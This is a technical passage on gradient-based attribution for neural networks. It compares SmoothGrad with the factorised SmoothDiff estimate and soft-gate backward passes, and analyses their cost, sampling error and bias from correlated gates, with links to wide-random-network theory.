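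With 20 samples, WassersteinGrad took 14.6 seconds per map, compared with 7.4 for SmoothGrad and 0.4 for a plain gradient. Over 100 rainfall events, its maps for one-hour forecasts changed direction about 21 times less than SmoothGrad's under small changes to the input. The paper measures faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked grid points. On this measure, the two methods hardly differed for five-hour forecasts. WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, each with a standard error of about 0.017.

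The large gain in stability is hard to interpret because blurring also makes maps more stable, and a map that is identical for every input would be perfectly stable. In a smaller test on 25 events, a setting that blurred the barycentre more strongly reduced the changes in direction by another factor of six.

Taking absolute values also discards the sign. A second version of WassersteinGrad restores it by multiplying the barycentre by the plain gradient at the original input. But on the same 25 events, its maps changed direction about ten times as much as those from the barycentre alone, because the plain gradient is itself unstable.

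The ordinary average is still a valid estimate of the smoothed gradient when an attribution moves under noise, because the gradient of the smoothed function is spread over all the positions where the attribution appears. The barycentre describes the typical shape and position of the noisy maps, which is not the gradient of the smoothed forecast.

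## Averaging each layer separately: the SmoothDiff method

SmoothGrad multiplies the Jacobians of all layers for each noisy copy and then averages the products. SmoothDiff, the method of Hill and colleagues, instead averages each layer's Jacobian over the noise and then multiplies the averages. This also approximates the smoothed gradient $g_\sigma(x)$, and in a deep network it can take far fewer samples. The estimate is biased, however, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

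### The factorised estimate

In the digit classifier with two hidden layers, only the gates change with the noise, so the outer factors $v$ and $W_1$ move out of the average:

$$g_\sigma(x)^\top=v^\top\,\mathbb{E}[D_2W_2D_1]\,W_1,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ contain the gates at $x+\varepsilon$. To take the remaining average apart, write each gate matrix as its mean plus a fluctuation, $D_\ell=\bar D_\ell+\Delta_\ell$. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) splits Jacobians in the same way to analyse how depth adds noise to training gradients. Multiplying out gives four terms, and the two with a single fluctuation average to zero:

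$$\mathbb{E}[D_2W_2D_1]=\bar D_2W_2\bar D_1+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_2W_2\Delta_1].$$

The last term is the cross-layer covariance. Dropping it gives the factorised estimate

$$\tilde g(x)^\top=v^\top\bar D_2\,W_2\,\bar D_1\,W_1.$$

This expression has the same form as the plain gradient, except that the diagonal matrices contain expected gates, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Each additional hidden layer adds factors to the product.

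SmoothDiff's error comes from treating the gates along each path from a pixel to the output as if they opened independently. The expected gates involve no approximation. For example, a second-layer unit's expected gate is the probability that the unit is active when the noise passes through the real first layer. Dependence between gates in the same layer causes no error, because each path passes through only one unit per layer.

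With one hidden ReLU layer and a linear output, $f(x)=v^\top\max(0,W_1x+b_1)+c$, there is only one factor that varies, so

$$g_\sigma(x)^\top=\mathbb{E}[v^\top D_1W_1]=v^\top\bar D_1W_1=\tilde g(x)^\top,$$

and the factorisation is exact. The smoothed gradients computed for the two-pixel network in the first section are therefore also its factorised estimates. The linear output matters here. If $f$ is a probability instead of a class score, the derivative of the final conversion also changes with the noise, which makes two varying factors and leaves a covariance between them. Conversely, a deep network can meet the condition as well, if the noise flips gates in only one of its layers.

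### The algorithm and its cost

One way to compute the factorised estimate is to measure the expected gates in noisy forward passes:

1. Draw $N$ noise images, add each to the input and run the noisy copies forward through the unchanged network.
2. For every ReLU unit, record the share of runs in which it was active. A unit active in 42 of 50 runs gets an expected gate of 0.84.
3. Start a single backward pass from the chosen class score. Wherever ordinary backpropagation multiplies by a gate, multiply by the recorded share instead.
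4. The vector that arrives at the input is the estimate.

Automatic differentiation software keeps a derivative rule for each operation, so implementing SmoothDiff only requires overwriting the rule for the ReLU. Hill and colleagues describe the method as easy to implement because it targets only the nonlinearities responsible for shattered gradients.

The forward passes still use the original network with hard gates. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) stresses this advantage of softening only the backward pass. Replacing every ReLU with a smooth function, as the SoftPlus method does, also changes the activations in later layers and the prediction to be explained.

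The two methods need the following for one input:

| | SmoothGrad, $n$ samples | Factorised estimate, $N$ samples |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | $n$ | $N$ |
| Backward passes for one class | $n$ | 1 |
| Backward passes for each further class | $n$ | 1 |
| Running averages in memory | one per pixel | one per hidden unit |

With 50 samples each, SmoothGrad takes 100 passes and the factorised estimate takes 51. The difference grows with the number of classes to be mapped, because the expected gates don't depend on the class. For all ten digits, SmoothGrad needs 50 forward and 500 backward passes, while the factorised estimate needs 50 forward and 10 backward passes.

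The factorised estimate has to store more averages than SmoothGrad. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to about 9.6 million values for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, so the expected gates need about 38 megabytes at four bytes each, while the SmoothGrad average needs only 0.6 megabytes. But SmoothGrad also has to keep the gates of each noisy copy until that copy's backward pass, so its memory use grows with the number of copies a graphics processor handles at once. The noisy runs of the factorised estimate have no backward pass, so the software can discard a layer's activations once it has updated the averages and computed the next layer.

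### Why it needs fewer samples

The recorded share for a unit with expected gate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. This is at most $0.5/\sqrt N$, reached at $p=\tfrac12$, or 0.07 with 50 samples. SmoothGrad instead averages gradients that each contain the product of all the gates in one noisy run, and this product can vary far more relative to its mean.

Writing out the averages shows where the gain comes from. If $D_\ell^{(k)}$ contains the gates of layer $\ell$ in run $k$, the sampled factorised estimate for two hidden layers is

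$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=1}^N\sum_{l=1}^N v^\top D_2^{(k)}\,W_2\,D_1^{(l)}\,W_1.$$

SmoothDiff combines the first-layer gates of every run with the second-layer gates of every run, whereas SmoothGrad uses only the $N$ combinations in which both come from the same run. For ten layers and 50 runs, there are $50^{10}$ combinations, or about $10^{17}$, and a single backward pass sums them.

Suppose that in four noisy runs, a first-layer unit is active in runs 1 and 2, and a second-layer unit in runs 3 and 4. The path through both units is never open, so SmoothGrad estimates its probability of being open as 0. The factorised estimate is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.25$. If the units are independent and each is active half the time, 0.25 is correct and SmoothGrad's error is due to chance in the small sample. But if the second unit is active only when the first is not, the correct value is 0, and adding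 more runs does not fix the factorised estimate.

The sampling error is easy to compute for a path of $L$ independent gates that are each open half the time. A single noisy run finds the path open with probability $1/2^L$, so SmoothGrad's relative error is $\sqrt{(2^L-1)/N}$. For the product of $L$ separate averages it is $\sqrt{(1+1/N)^L-1}$, or roughly $\sqrt{L/N}$. With 50 samples, this gives:

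| Gates on the path | Relative error of SmoothGrad | Relative error of the factorised estimate | SmoothGrad samples for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 298 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.47 | about 4,700 |

The two errors in the first row are equal because, with one hidden layer, averaging the gates gives the same estimate as averaging the gradients when both use the same noise. The factorised estimate therefore saves backward passes but doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

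The same ratios apply to a whole derivative, which is a sum over many paths, if the weights are random and independent with mean zero. Different paths are then uncorrelated, as in the analysis by Balduzzi and colleagues, and their squared errors add up. The ratios depend more on the assumption that every gate is open half the time. If half of the units are active in 95 per cent of the noisy copies and the other half in 5 per cent, SmoothGrad needs only about 1.6 times as many samples as SmoothDiff in a ten-layer network. The saving is therefore large only when the noise flips many gates.

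The rate $\sqrt{L/N}$ reflects how errors propagate backwards through the layers. *Unbiased Approximate Vector-Jacobian Products for Efficient Backpropagation* (2026) analyses networks in which random estimates replace each layer's exact Jacobian. It splits the variance at each layer into a part added by that layer's own estimate and a part inherited from later layers. In the factorised estimate, an error in one layer's expected gates likewise passes through the averaged Jacobians of the other layers. While these errors are small, each layer adds its own contribution to the variance. In contrast, a single noisy run multiplies the gates together, so the relative variance of their product grows like $2^L$.

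The same paper proves that the complete gradient is unbiased if each layer's estimate is correct on average, whatever the estimates for the later layers turned out to be. Using the same noisy runs for every layer violates this condition. For two hidden layers, the average result is

$$\tilde g(x)+\frac{g_\sigma(x)-\tilde g(x)}{N}.$$

With one run, the method returns an ordinary noisy gradient, which is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed gradient. With 50 runs, the average result lies 2 per cent of the way from the factorised estimate to the smoothed gradient. Drawing fresh noise for each layer would remove this shift towards the smoothed gradient, but the shift is helpful and removing it takes more forward passes.

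Antithetic pairs also help more when each gate is averaged separately, because they reduce sampling error much more for a single gate than for a path of many gates. In the factorised estimate, they can reduce this error at every unit whose input responds almost linearly to the noise.

### The reported speedup

Hill and colleagues report that SmoothDiff is over 100 times faster and performs very well in several experiments and benchmarks. Saving backward passes at most halves the work for a single map, so most of the speedup must come from SmoothDiff using far fewer samples than the SmoothGrad average it replaces.

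As a rough estimate, suppose forward and backward passes take equally long. SmoothGrad with $n$ samples then takes $2n$ units of time, and a single plain gradient takes two. A method that uses a full forward and backward pass can therefore be 100 times faster than SmoothGrad only if SmoothGrad uses at least 100 samples. The sampling algorithm above, with $N$ noisy runs, is $2n/(N+1)$ times faster than SmoothGrad. It is 100 times faster than SmoothGrad with 550 samples if $N=10$, and with 2,550 samples if $N=50$. In the example with ten independent gates, 50 noisy runs match about 4,700 SmoothGrad samples, so the algorithm is about 180 times faster.

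The speedup is smaller for people who already accept a rough SmoothGrad map. Beylier and colleagues used 20 samples, which took 40 passes. Switching to the factorised estimate could make their computation at most 20 times faster. Alternatively, they could use the same 40 passes for 39 noisy runs and one backward pass, which would reduce the sampling error instead of the computing time.

Speedups measured at equal sampling error also leave out the factorised estimate's bias. Unless the cross-layer covariance is zero, the factorised estimate does not converge to the smoothed gradient. SmoothGrad does, so it becomes more accurate with enough samples. A similar choice between approximation and sampling arises in differentiating computer programs. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) computes gradients of programs with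 if-statements by approximating the effect of Gaussian noise as the program runs. It also proposes a sampling estimator that avoids the assumptions behind this approximation.

### Units that are inactive without noise

A unit that is inactive for the original input can still have an expected gate well above zero, such as 0.16 if its input lies one standard deviation below zero. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* calls such units phantom activations and argues that they open spurious paths, which make the map highlight regions unrelated to the prediction.

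Satkiewicz and colleagues see the same effect as a benefit. They consider a score $\max(0,w_1^\top x)+\max(0,w_2^\top x)$ in which $w_1$ and $w_2$ respond to two parts of one larger feature. If $w_2^\top x$ is slightly negative, the plain gradient is $w_1$ and the second part is missing from the map. A soft gate keeps some of $w_2$, and the map no longer changes abruptly when a slightly different input activates the second unit.

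This disagreement concerns the smoothed gradient more than the factorisation. If a unit is active for 16 per cent of the noisy inputs, its contribution belongs in the average over those inputs. Whether it also belongs in an explanation of the original prediction depends on whether the explanation is meant to cover a single point or its neighbourhood. The factorisation can, however, add phantom paths of its own. Two units that are never active together can both have positive expected gates, and the factorised estimate then gives weight to a path through both, even though that path is closed for every noisy copy.

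### Soft gates from a single forward pass

Satkiewicz and colleagues use no noisy runs. Their SoftPullback takes the input $z$ that each ReLU unit receives from the unaltered image and replaces the unit's gate in the backward pass with a smooth function of $z$, such as $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ is 0.6 for all units. They justify this as the gate's expected value. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ were added to $z$, the unit would be active with probability $\Phi(z/\tau)$. They also assume that the inputs of different units vary independently, although independence between layers would be enough.

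SoftPullback therefore has the structure of the factorised estimate, but it assumes the expected gates instead of measuring them. Gaussian noise on the image affects some units more than others, depending for example on the size of their weights. A temperature of 0.6 shared by all units therefore does not correspond to any one noise level, so SoftPullback does not estimate $g_\sigma(x)$ for a particular $\sigma$.

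The authors compared it with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG11 and the transformer PVT. Three of their measures were:

| Network and method | Infidelity | Focus | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50, SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
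| VGG11, plain gradient | 100.1 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| VGG11, SmoothGrad | 52.0 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| VGG11, SoftPullback | 16.3 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| PVT, plain gradient | 8.9 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| PVT, SmoothGrad | 8.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| PVT, SoftPullback | 6.3 | 0.62 | 1.07 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that a map predicts when an image is altered and the actual change. Focus measures how much of the attribution falls on the target class in a mosaic of several photographs. Sensitivity is again the largest change in the map under small changes to the input. Higher values are better for Focus, and lower values are better for Infidelity and Sensitivity.

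On the two ReLU networks, SoftPullback did better than SmoothGrad on all three measures and took about as long as a plain gradient. This shows that a backward pass with soft gates can produce stable and well-localised maps, but none of the measures tests how close those maps are to the smoothed gradient. SoftPullback may have done better because it has no sampling error, because it smooths more strongly, or both.

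Satkiewicz and colleagues also combined the two kinds of smoothing by averaging SoftPullback maps over noisy copies. On ResNet-50, the averaged maps did worse than a single SoftPullback map on infidelity, Focus, sensitivity and two correlation measures of faithfulness. This fits the idea that the soft gates already stand in for the noise, so adding noise smooths the map twice.

The PVT results do not test expected gates, because this network already has smooth activations, which were left unchanged. On PVT, SoftPullback differs from the gradient because it ignores how gates, attention weights and normalisation statistics depend on the input, much as DAVE does.

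### Expected derivatives in networks that need noise

Measuring average derivatives in noisy forward passes and then going backwards once has a use outside attribution. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, trains networks of units that output only 0 or 1. Each unit compares its input $d$ with two independent noise values and outputs 1 if $d$ lies between them. If $F(d)$ is the probability that a noise value is at most $d$, the average output is

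$$2F(d)\,\big(1-F(d)\big),$$

a smooth bump, although every single output is a jump.

As with any step function, averaging the derivatives would give zero. Ikemoto instead shifts the input up and down by a small amount $h$, keeps the noise values the same, and divides the difference between the two average outputs by $2h$. Reusing the noise cancels most of the random error. A ReLU unit's output is continuous, so one can average its gates directly instead.

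The backward recursion then multiplies these average slopes by estimates of the weights, which Ikemoto also obtains from the forward passes. On a subset of the MNIST digits, networks with up to four hidden layers stayed within two percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary backpropagation. The experiment shows that averaged derivatives are good enough for training, but it provides little evidence about the error of factorisation, because the backpropagation baseline used the same averaged derivatives.

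### Smooth activations and layers that stay fixed

Many current vision networks have no hard gates. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. Of the networks it evaluates, only ResNet-101 is piecewise linear. ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, EVA-02 and EfficientNet use the similar SiLU, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks.

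The factorised estimate needs little adjustment for GELU or SiLU. Each unit's output still depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian is diagonal, and the method averages the derivative instead of the gate. For GELU, the derivative is $\Phi(z)+z\varphi(z)$, which lies between −0.13 and 1.13, so its average has a standard error of at most $0.63/\sqrt N$. With a single hidden layer and a linear output, the result remains exact.

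Some layers need no averaging because their Jacobians do not vary with the noise. Convolutions are fixed linear maps, and so is batch normalisation after training, when it uses stored means and variances. A skip connection adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian of the layers it bypasses. The identity is also constant, so the factorised estimate is exact for paths along skip connections unless they pass through varying layers elsewhere.

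### Max pooling

The Jacobian of a max-pooling layer has one row per window, with a 1 at the position of the largest value and 0s elsewhere. Averaging over the noise replaces these entries with each position's probability of holding the largest value. Suppose a window contains the values 1.0 and 0.9, and each receives independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. The first value is then larger with probability 0.76, so the first position receives 76 per cent of the gradient and the second 24 per cent, whereas the plain gradient would go entirely to the first.

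SmoothDiff estimates these probabilities by counting how often each position in a window holds the maximum during the noisy forward passes. This takes one counter per position in each window, or four per output for two-by-two windows. Satkiewicz and colleagues interpret their softened max pooling the same way, but they again compute the weights from a single forward pass.

If max pooling directly follows a ReLU, it is better to average the two steps together. Suppose two units have independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero, and ties are broken evenly. Each unit is active half the time and wins half the time, so averaging the steps separately gives it a weight of $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.25$. But a winner is more likely than usual to be active. At least one input is positive with probability 0.75, and the winner is then active, so by symmetry each unit is both active and the winner with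 probability 0.375. Counting how often both happen together takes no extra passes and removes the error from averaging these two steps separately.

### Layer normalisation and attention

Transformers normalise the vector at each position of the image using statistics of that same vector. For a vector $z$ with $m$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the normalised vector is $y=(z-\mu\mathbf 1)/s$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Its Jacobian is

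$$J=\frac1s\left(I-\frac{\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top}{m}-\frac{yy^\top}{m}\right).$$

Every output depends on every input, so the average Jacobian is a full matrix. ViT-Base has 197 positions, 768 entries per position and 25 normalisation layers. Storing all the average matrices would take about 2.9 billion numbers, or 11.6 gigabytes.

The backward pass needs only the product of the average matrix with the incoming gradient $u$, though, and this is an average of products:

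$$u^\top\bar J=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N u^\top J^{(k)}.$$

One can therefore save the normalised vectors and standard deviations from the noisy runs, send the same gradient $u$ through the layer once for each run, and average the results before continuing to the next layer. With 50 runs, the saved values take up about 0.76 gigabytes. Each large weight matrix still needs only one multiplication.

The same procedure works for attention. At each position, an attention head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Its output is $o_i=\sum_jA_{ij}v_j$, where the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive, add up to 1 over $j$, and depend on the products of $q_i$ with all the keys. The derivative with respect to the values is $A$ itself, so its average is the average attention matrix. The derivative with respect to a query of length $r$ is more complicated:

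$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial q_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_jA_{ij}\,(v_j-o_i)\,k_j^\top.$$

In an attention layer, the attention weights, values, outputs and keys all vary with the noise. Averaging each of them separately would ignore how they depend on each other, while propagating the gradient through the whole attention step in each run preserves that dependence.

This takes little computation because the attention step contains no large weight matrices. In ViT-Base, it accounts for only about 4 per cent of the multiplications in a pass, so 50 backward passes through the attention steps take about as much computation as two through the whole network. The factorised estimate would need 50 forward passes and the equivalent of roughly three backward passes, plus a smaller amount of computation for the normalisation and GELU layers.

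Satkiewicz and colleagues are cautious about softening attention and layer normalisation because local independence is less plausible there. Averaging each step's complete Jacobian removes this problem within steps but not between them. ViT-Base has 49 varying steps in a row, counting two normalisations, one attention step and one GELU layer in each of its 12 blocks, and a final normalisation. The factorised estimate treats all 49 Jacobians as uncorrelated.

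Averaging over larger groups of layers is a compromise. For example, one can send the incoming gradient through a whole transformer block for each noisy run and average only at the block's input. The estimate then keeps all covariances within the block and neglects only those between blocks. Larger groups leave fewer sources of bias, but they require more backward computation and give fewer combinations of independent runs, which raises the sampling error. Grouping all layers into one block gives SmoothGrad.

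## The error from treating layers as independent

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a covariance. For two random numbers $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathbb{E}[AB]=\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B]+\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive if $A$ and $B$ tend to be large together, and negative if one tends to be small when the other is large. The same identity holds for Jacobians, with matrix products in place of ordinary products. The factorised estimate omits the covariance.

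### One covariance term for each added layer

Let $J_1,\dots,J_L$ be the Jacobians of the layers that vary with the noise, counted from the input, with the fixed weight matrices absorbed into them. Write $P_\ell=J_\ell\cdots J_1$ for the product of the first $\ell$, and a bar for an average over the noise. Adding layer $\ell$ to the product gives

$$\mathbb{E}[P_\ell]=\bar J_\ell\,\mathbb{E}[P_{\ell-1}]+C_\ell,\qquad C_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Big[(J_\ell-\bar J_\ell)\big(P_{\ell-1}-\mathbb{E}[P_{\ell-1}]\big)\Big].$$

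The same step applies to $\mathbb{E}[P_{\ell-1}]$, then to $\mathbb{E}[P_{\ell-2}]$, and so on down to the first layer. The result is a telescoping sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[P_L]=\bar J_L\cdots\bar J_1+\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\bar J_L\cdots\bar J_{\ell+1}\,C_\ell .$$

The first term is the factorised estimate. Every layer after the first adds one covariance term, which is multiplied by the averaged Jacobians of any layers above it. With three layers, the neglected part is $\bar J_3C_2+C_3$.

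$C_3$ compares the third layer with the product of the first two, so it can be large even if no two layers are correlated. Suppose two gates open independently, each half the time, and a third opens exactly when the first two agree. Any two of these gates are independent, but all three are open together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth we would expect if all three were independent.

All of these terms are bias, so more noisy runs do not remove them.

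### The same error, path by path

In the sum over paths from a pixel to the output, let $w_\gamma$ be the product of the weights along path $\gamma$. The smoothed gradient and the factorised estimate differ only in the probability they attach to each path:

$$\text{smoothed: }\sum_\gamma w_\gamma\,P(\text{all gates on }\gamma\text{ open}),\qquad \text{factorised: }\sum_\gamma w_\gamma\prod_{k\in\gamma}P(\text{gate }k\text{ open}).$$

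Earlier theory made stronger assumptions about paths than the factorised estimate, which gives each path its own probability. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) assumes that every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) describes this model and states that the model's assumptions were made for the sake of analysis and do not hold.

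### Two networks with one input

Two small networks show that treating layers as independent can make the estimate too small or too large. Each has one input, set to 0, with standard normal noise $z$ added. The first network is $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x)-1)$. Its first gate is open when $z>0$, with probability 0.5, and its second is open when $z>1$, with probability 0.159. The first gate is always open when the second is, so the true smoothed gradient is 0.159. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.079, half the correct value.

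The second network is $\text{ReLU}(0.1-\text{ReLU}(x))$. Its second gate is open when $z<0.1$, which has probability 0.540. Both gates are open only when $z$ is between 0 and 0.1, which has probability 0.040. The slope there is −1, so the true smoothed gradient is −0.040. The factorised value is $-0.5\times0.540=-0.27$, nearly seven times too large in magnitude.

Combining the two networks can reverse the sign or cancel part of the error:

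| Function | True smoothed gradient | Factorised value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.159 | 0.079 | −0.079 |
| Second network | −0.040 | −0.270 | −0.230 |
| First plus second | 0.119 | −0.191 | −0.309 |
| First minus second | 0.198 | 0.349 | 0.151 |

The sum has a positive smoothed gradient, but the factorised estimate reports that the input lowers the output.

The first two errors are both negative because treating the layers as independent leaves out a positive term, the weight between two units times the covariance of their gates. If the weight is positive, an active first unit makes the second more likely to be active, so the covariance is positive. If the weight is negative, the covariance is also negative, and the product is still positive. Only a negative output weight reverses the sign of the error, which is why subtracting the second network removes some of it.

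### Ten gates that open together

The error can be much larger on longer paths. If ten gates always open together, with probability one half, the true probability that the path is open is 0.5, but the factorised estimate is $0.5^{10}\approx0.001$. Applying a ReLU ten times in a row produces this case, because the last nine applications leave the output of the first unchanged.

Gates do not have to move in lockstep for the error to matter. Suppose that in a fraction $\rho$ of the noisy copies a single fair coin decides all $L$ gates on a path, and in the rest each gate has its own fair coin. Any two gates then have correlation $\rho$, and the path is open with probability

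$$\frac{\rho}{2}+\frac{1-\rho}{2^L}.$$

Dividing this by the factorised value $1/2^L$ shows how far the estimate falls short:

| Gates on the path | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 times | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 6.1 times | 52 times | 512 times |

A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters for two gates but leads to a 52-fold underestimate for ten.

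If the estimate shrank every path's contribution by the same factor, the heat map would be weaker but keep its pattern, and rescaling it for display would hide the error. The pattern changes when some paths shrink more than others. In a network with skip connections, for example, short paths pass through fewer gates than long ones, so a positive dependence shared by all gates would shrink long paths more and shift the estimate towards short ones.

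### Small noise

If the noise is weak enough to leave almost all gates fixed, there is little to covary. The network $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x)-1)$ shows this at the input 1.5, where both gates are open without noise:

| Noise level | True smoothed gradient | Factorised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.840 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.645 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.355 |

Using small noise does not remove the error if the input lies on several borders at once. For $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x))$ at $x=0$, the true smoothed gradient is 0.5 and the factorised value is 0.25 at every noise level.

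### Wide layers with random weights

Errors can also cancel across many units. In a network with two hidden layers, let $u_i$ be the weight from a pixel to first-layer unit $i$, $W_{ji}$ the weight from there to second-layer unit $j$, and $v_j$ the output weight of unit $j$. With $G_i$ and $G'_j$ for the two gates, the neglected term for this pixel is

$$b=\sum_j\sum_i v_j\,W_{ji}\,u_i\operatorname{Cov}(G'_j,G_i).$$

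In wide networks with random weights, the units within a layer are only weakly correlated. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical covariance between two different units at about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, while each unit's variance stays roughly constant. The networks in that paper have as many inputs as hidden units, and each input receives its own noise.

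A rough calculation under these conditions shows how large $b$ is. Each first-layer unit supplies only a small part of the input of unit $j$, in proportion to $W_{ji}$. Opening its gate therefore changes the probability of the second gate in the same proportion, so the covariance is about $cW_{ji}$ for some positive $c$. Inserting this gives

$$b\approx c\sum_i u_i\sum_j v_j\,W_{ji}^2 .$$

The squares are all positive, so the random signs of $W$ no longer cause any cancellation. The terms still partly cancel because $u$ and $v$ have random signs, so $b$ is about $1/\sqrt n$ of the gradient, or 6 per cent for 256 units, ignoring constant factors. Indirect effects through other first-layer units are at most of the same order.

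Both conditions matter. If all the output weights $v_j$ are equal, the terms in the sum over $j$ no longer cancel, and the bias is comparable to the gradient at any width. If the network has only one input, the same noise value controls every first-layer gate. The slope of a second-layer unit's input and that unit's gate then both depend on this value, and adding more first-layer units does not remove the covariance between them.

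### The gradient independence assumption

The squared weights are also a problem in the theory of wide networks with random weights. Calculating a gradient uses each weight matrix $W$ twice, in the forward pass and, transposed, in the backward pass. The gradient independence assumption replaces the backward copy with an independent random matrix. The gates depend on the forward copy, so under this assumption they no longer depend on the weights used in the backward pass.

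The assumption gave accurate predictions of experiments before anyone had proved it, even though it looks wrong because the two matrices are the same. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) says it is used throughout this literature and cites excellent agreement with measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. In *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, Yang (2019) proved that it is correct under certain conditions as the width grows. In a recurrent network with 1,000 units, Yang's limit formulas matched the measured gradient lengths over 20 backward steps so closely that the curves overlapped.

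*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) gives an easily checked condition for this assumption. The output weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters, and appear nowhere else in the network. The condition involves only the output layer, even though the assumption is about the hidden layers, because any interaction between a matrix and its own transpose has to pass through the output weights, whose random signs cancel it on average.

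Yang's counterexample breaks the condition by averaging the last layer. The network has a first layer of $n$ units that all equal 1, a random $n\times n$ matrix $W$ whose entries have variance $1/n$, a squaring step instead of a ReLU, and an output that is the mean of the squares. Scaled by $n$, the derivative with respect to first-layer unit $\alpha$ is

$$2\sum_\beta\sum_\gamma W_{\beta\alpha}W_{\beta\gamma}.$$

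If the backward pass used an independent copy of the weights, every term would average to zero. But it uses the same weights, so the terms with $\gamma=\alpha$ are the squares $W_{\beta\alpha}^2$. There are $n$ of them with mean $1/n$, so the derivative averages 2 regardless of the layer's width. If the output weights $v_\beta$ are random with mean zero, each square gets a random sign and the average is zero again.

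This is the sum $\sum_jv_jW_{ji}^2$ from the bias calculation, and whether it cancels depends on the same property of the output weights. In an earlier paper, Yang also lists global mean pooling in the last layer as a case where the assumption fails. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) corrects for such cases. If a matrix $A$ is a polynomial in $W$ and $W^\top$, applying it to a vector independent of $W$ gives $\tau$ times that vector plus independent noise of mean zero, where $\tau$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $A$ divided by $n$. In the counterexample, $A=W^\top W$ and $\tau=1$, so multiplying by the factor of 2 from the squaring step gives the correct mean of 2.

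### Random weights and random inputs

These proofs do not apply directly to the factorised estimate. The gradient independence assumption concerns an average over many networks with different random weights, usually at one or a few fixed inputs, whereas a smoothed gradient is an average over inputs to one network with fixed weights. Wu and colleagues borrow terms from statistical physics for this distinction, calling an average over weights annealed and an average over inputs to a given network quenched.

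The gates of a ReLU network can be independent in the annealed sense but strongly dependent in the quenched sense. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) proves that, at a single input, the output of a ReLU network with random weights has the same distribution as the output of a linear network in which an independent fair coin switches each unit on or off. The coins are fair because flipping the signs of weights opens and closes gates in every combination without changing the weights' distribution. *Spurious Local Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) similarly shows, for one way of drawing the initial weights, that each added hidden layer halves the probability that a path is active.

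Input noise does not change the weights. In the chain of ten ReLUs, every weight is fixed at 1, and the noise opens either all ten gates or none. A covariance that averages to zero over random weights can still be positive in one network and negative in another, and an attribution is always computed for a particular network. The proofs therefore help identify which terms can cancel, and the $1/\sqrt n$ estimate above applies this idea to a fixed network. However, a theorem about the annealed average does not bound the bias of a single heat map.

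### Depth

The results for wide networks usually hold the number of layers fixed while the width grows, as Yang's 2019 paper notes for its own proofs. They become less accurate as depth grows relative to width. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) studies random ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. It measures how much the squared length of the gradient with respect to the weights varies between draws of the weights. In an infinitely wide network of fixed depth, this squared length is the same for every draw. The paper's measure of variation in a finite network is the average of the squared length's square divided by the square of its average, which equals 1 if there is no variation.

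The formula gives a ratio of about 1.3 when the depth is a tenth of the width, and about 23 when the two are equal. These values assume that the input is as wide as the hidden layers and that the initial weights are scaled to neither shrink nor inflate gradients. With smaller initial weights, the ratio tends to 1 even in deep networks.

Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, trace how such deviations build up. Given the activations of one layer, the inputs to the next are exactly Gaussian over the random weights. But their common variance depends on those activations and fluctuates from draw to draw, so all units in the layer share a random scale. Each further layer adds to this shared fluctuation. The fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian, is about

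$$3\left[\left(1+\frac5n\right)^{\ell}-1\right]$$

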